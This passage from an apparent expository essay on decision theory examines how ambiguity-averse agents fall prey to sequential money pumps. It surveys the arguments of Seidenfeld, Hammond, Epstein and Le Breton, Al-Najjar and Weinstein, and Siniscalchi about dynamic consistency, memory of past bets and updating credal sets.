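| Worst-case rule without memory, sophisticated | Pays to avoid the news | (0.46, 0.46) |
| Worst-case rule without memory, naive | Swaps whatever it learns | (0.40, 0.60) |
| Worst-case rule with the enlarged set | Swaps whatever it learns | (0.40, 0.60) |
| Adopts the member that gives U 0.6 | Swaps only if H and U do not match | (0.49, 0.49) |
| Adopts the member that gives U 0.4 | Swaps whatever it learns | (0.40, 0.60) |
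| Worst-case rule with a virtual interval | Swaps only if H and U do not match | (0.49, 0.49) |

Refusing every offer is worth (0.48, 0.48). Only the sophisticated agent without a memory does worse than this under both members.

### What earlier arguments assumed

Economists and philosophers had long known that ambiguity aversion causes problems when an agent makes a series of choices. Their results rest on stronger assumptions, so a defender of ambiguity aversion could hope to resist their results by rejecting one of those assumptions.

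Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, starts from the popular response to Ellsberg's choices of giving up independence and keeping complete preferences. As Elga and Gustafsson describe the result, it concerns lotteries with known chances whose prizes can also depend on unknown facts. If an agent has complete preferences that violate independence but meet a dominance condition and a continuity condition, it can end up with something it initially considered worse than what it could have guaranteed. The result relies on a strong form of backward induction.

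A hedge shows how this can happen. Suppose a fair coin toss will decide whether an agent without a memory gets a bet on U or a bet against U. Before the toss, this gamble is worth 0.50 under both members of the agent's set of probabilities. After the toss, the agent will hold a single bet worth 0.40 at worst, and it would sell either bet for a sure 0.45. If it expects that offer, it will accept a sure 0.46 before the toss, although it could have kept the 0.50 by refusing both offers.

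According to the journal's *Editors note*, Seidenfeld preferred to give up the requirement that preferences be complete, because Isaac Levi's theory does this and avoids the incoherence. He did not conclude that everyone should maximise expected utility. McClennen took the opposite side on completeness. Gustafsson's argument against gaps therefore targets the option Seidenfeld recommended.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers rules that specify the acceptable choices at every point of every finite decision tree. The consequences a rule accepts must depend only on which consequences are available, not on how the tree arranges them. The rule must also permit the same choices in the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were a separate tree. Hammond proves that any such rule amounts to maximising a complete, transitive ranking that satisfies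 independence. If the rule also responds continuously to changes in the chances, the agent maximises expected utility.

Hammond calls the condition about available consequences "consequentialism". Economists now often use that name for separability, which is closer to Hammond's condition about the remaining part of a tree. The two worst-case agents in the coin example each violate a different condition. The agent without a memory would choose the plan worth 0.49 if it could commit at the start, but it gets only 0.46 when it chooses step by step. The agent with a virtual interval gets 0.49 either way, but after the news it chooses differently than it would if it faced only the remaining choice.

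Grilo (2026), in a summary also called *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, points out that Hammond's rule must always accept at least one option and may accept several. If it accepts both options in a single pair, they count as tied under the theorem, though an agent that could not compare them might behave in the same way. But no complete ranking fits everything that an agent with gaps in its preferences may choose from different menus of bets on red and green, so such an agent must violate one of Hammond's conditions. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, criticises Hammond's argument and proposes one based on sure losses instead.

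Epstein and Le Breton showed in 1993 that dynamic consistency for all flows of information requires a single probability function. As Elga and Gustafsson explain, this result uses a version of Savage's axioms without the sure-thing principle. Under one of the remaining axioms, which of two propositions an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. An agent that would rather bet on the coin than on U when the prize is 1,000, but not when it is 1, violates this axiom. Some philosophers and economists think that beliefs may reasonably depend on what is at stake, so such an agent could ignore Epstein and Le Breton's result. Elga and Gustafsson's argument still applies to this agent, because it needs only one pair of prizes for which the agent is ambiguity-averse.

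### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's challenge

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), a later version of their critique, Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice is rational if the person would not regret it after seeing an analysis of it that adds no new information. People who judge an event less likely than one of its parts fail this test, because they feel embarrassed when someone explains the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices also fail it, once people see what those choices lead to in a series of decisions.

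Their example for naive agents uses the 90-ball urn. An agent can take a free bet that pays 10 if the ball is red or blue. Or it can pay a small fee for a bet that pays 10 if the ball is blue and otherwise lets it choose between 10 on red and 10 on green. The agent pays the fee because it prefers to bet on green or blue, and it plans to choose green. But when it learns that the ball is not blue, it chooses red, so it has paid for the bet on red or blue that it could have had for free.

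Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought that a sophisticated agent would avoid such dominated choices, and objected only that it would refuse free information. But in Elga and Gustafsson's pump, even a sophisticated agent pays a fee and ends up worse off in every state than if it had refused all the offers.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that no principle of rationality determines whether a theory of ambiguity should give up dynamic consistency, separability or some of the possible attitudes to ambiguity. On this view, critics who find the results embarrassing are expressing their own preferences about theories.

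Siniscalchi, however, requires that a rational agent avoid strictly dominated choices, and rejects naive choice for that reason. In Elga and Gustafsson's pump, the sophisticated agent seems to violate this requirement too. Siniscalchi's best answer is that such an agent chooses among the plans it will actually follow. Refusing every offer is not one of them, because the agent knows that it would swap. By paying 0.02, it commits itself to keeping 0.46 instead of ending up with 0.40.

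Whether the agent's choice is dominated thus depends on whether a plan counts as available when the agent could carry it out but knows that it won't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would say that it does. They accept that a smoker may throw away cigarettes to avoid temptation, because nobody can reason away an addiction. But they regard an attitude to ambiguity as part of a model that a person has built to think about uncertainty and can revise. Siniscalchi answers that the theorist should start from the preferences that remain after the agent has had time to reconsider them. If those preferences are still inconsistent, the agent's wish to commit itself is as legitimate as the smoker's.

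This defends the agent against the charge that it is confused, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on what the agent would still endorse after reflection. An agent that compares the methods can see that it would get 0.49 under both members by remembering its old bet and only 0.46 by forgetting it. To keep forgetting the bet, it would need a strong reason to think that the bet should not count.

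### Should the old bet still count?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer such a reason. Suppose an agent can pay S for a prize of 10 if a ball is blue. If the ball is not blue, the agent will then choose between a prize of 10 if it is red and a prize of 10 if it is green, whether or not it has paid. Its best plans are to pay and then choose green, worth 6.67 − S, or not to pay and then choose red, worth 3.33. It therefore pays if S is below 3.33. If the ball is not blue, an agent that keeps to its plan will choose green when S is 3 and red when S is 4, although the two situations differ only in money it has already spent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the sunk-cost fallacy.

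Siniscalchi does not find the example compelling. The cost determines only whether the agent buys the prize on blue. Even if the prize were free, an agent that had it would choose green and an agent without it would choose red. So the later choice depends on the lost chance of winning on blue. The comparison with a bad investment therefore no longer applies, but it is still puzzling why a lost chance should matter.

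A second complaint is that the agent's beliefs would depend on whether it had paid for the prize on blue, even though it had learned the same thing either way. If the probability of green can be anything from 0 to 2/3 at the start, updating every member of the set after the agent learns that the ball is not blue leaves that range unchanged. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules discard some members to keep the agent to its plan when S is 3, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein calculate that green would then have a probability of at least 1/3.

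Siniscalchi shares this worry and gives another example, adapted here to use whole balls. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 31 are red and the rest are yellow. The agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow and can bet on black or red. If yellow would have paid nothing, the agent planned to bet on black, and the rule that keeps the most ambiguity retains every possibility from 0 to 30 red balls. If yellow would have paid the prize, the agent planned to bet on red, and the rule retains only 30 or 31 red balls. The same news therefore leaves the agent with a lot of ambiguity in the first case and hardly any in the second. Siniscalchi objects that ambiguity is supposed to depend on an agent's information, not on prizes it has missed.

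The virtual interval largely avoids this complaint. The agent updates every member regardless of its past bets, so its beliefs depend only on the evidence, and only its choices depend on its history. But this may not satisfy economists who, like Siniscalchi, treat preferences as basic and credal sets as a convenient way to represent them. For them, only preferences matter, and two agents with the same information can still prefer different bets.

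In another reply to the critique, Nehring argues that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness, not at avoiding ambiguity. Robust choice depends on context, so it can legitimately violate the usual requirements of consistency between choices. On this view, imposing those requirements anyway results in ambiguity aversion, which Nehring calls only "semi-rational".

Agents with credal sets can defend their use of memory in one more way. In the coin example, the two worst-case agents choose differently only when H and U match. The bet on H is then worth 0.58 under one member of the credal set and 0.38 under the other, while the bet against U is worth 0.40 and 0.60, so neither bet is better under both. If the agent counts only comparisons on which both members agree as preferences, and uses the worst-case rule only to settle the rest, it can keep the bet on H without acting against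 any preference. Elga and Gustafsson's argument does not apply to such an agent, because its preferences are incomplete.

But Gustafsson's argument against gaps does apply to this agent. If the agent replies that the worst-case ranking is its real preference, it has no gaps, and Elga and Gustafsson's argument applies again. So the agent is open to a money pump on either description of its preferences, as long as it keeps ranking known chances above unknown ones and never lets its past bets affect its choices.
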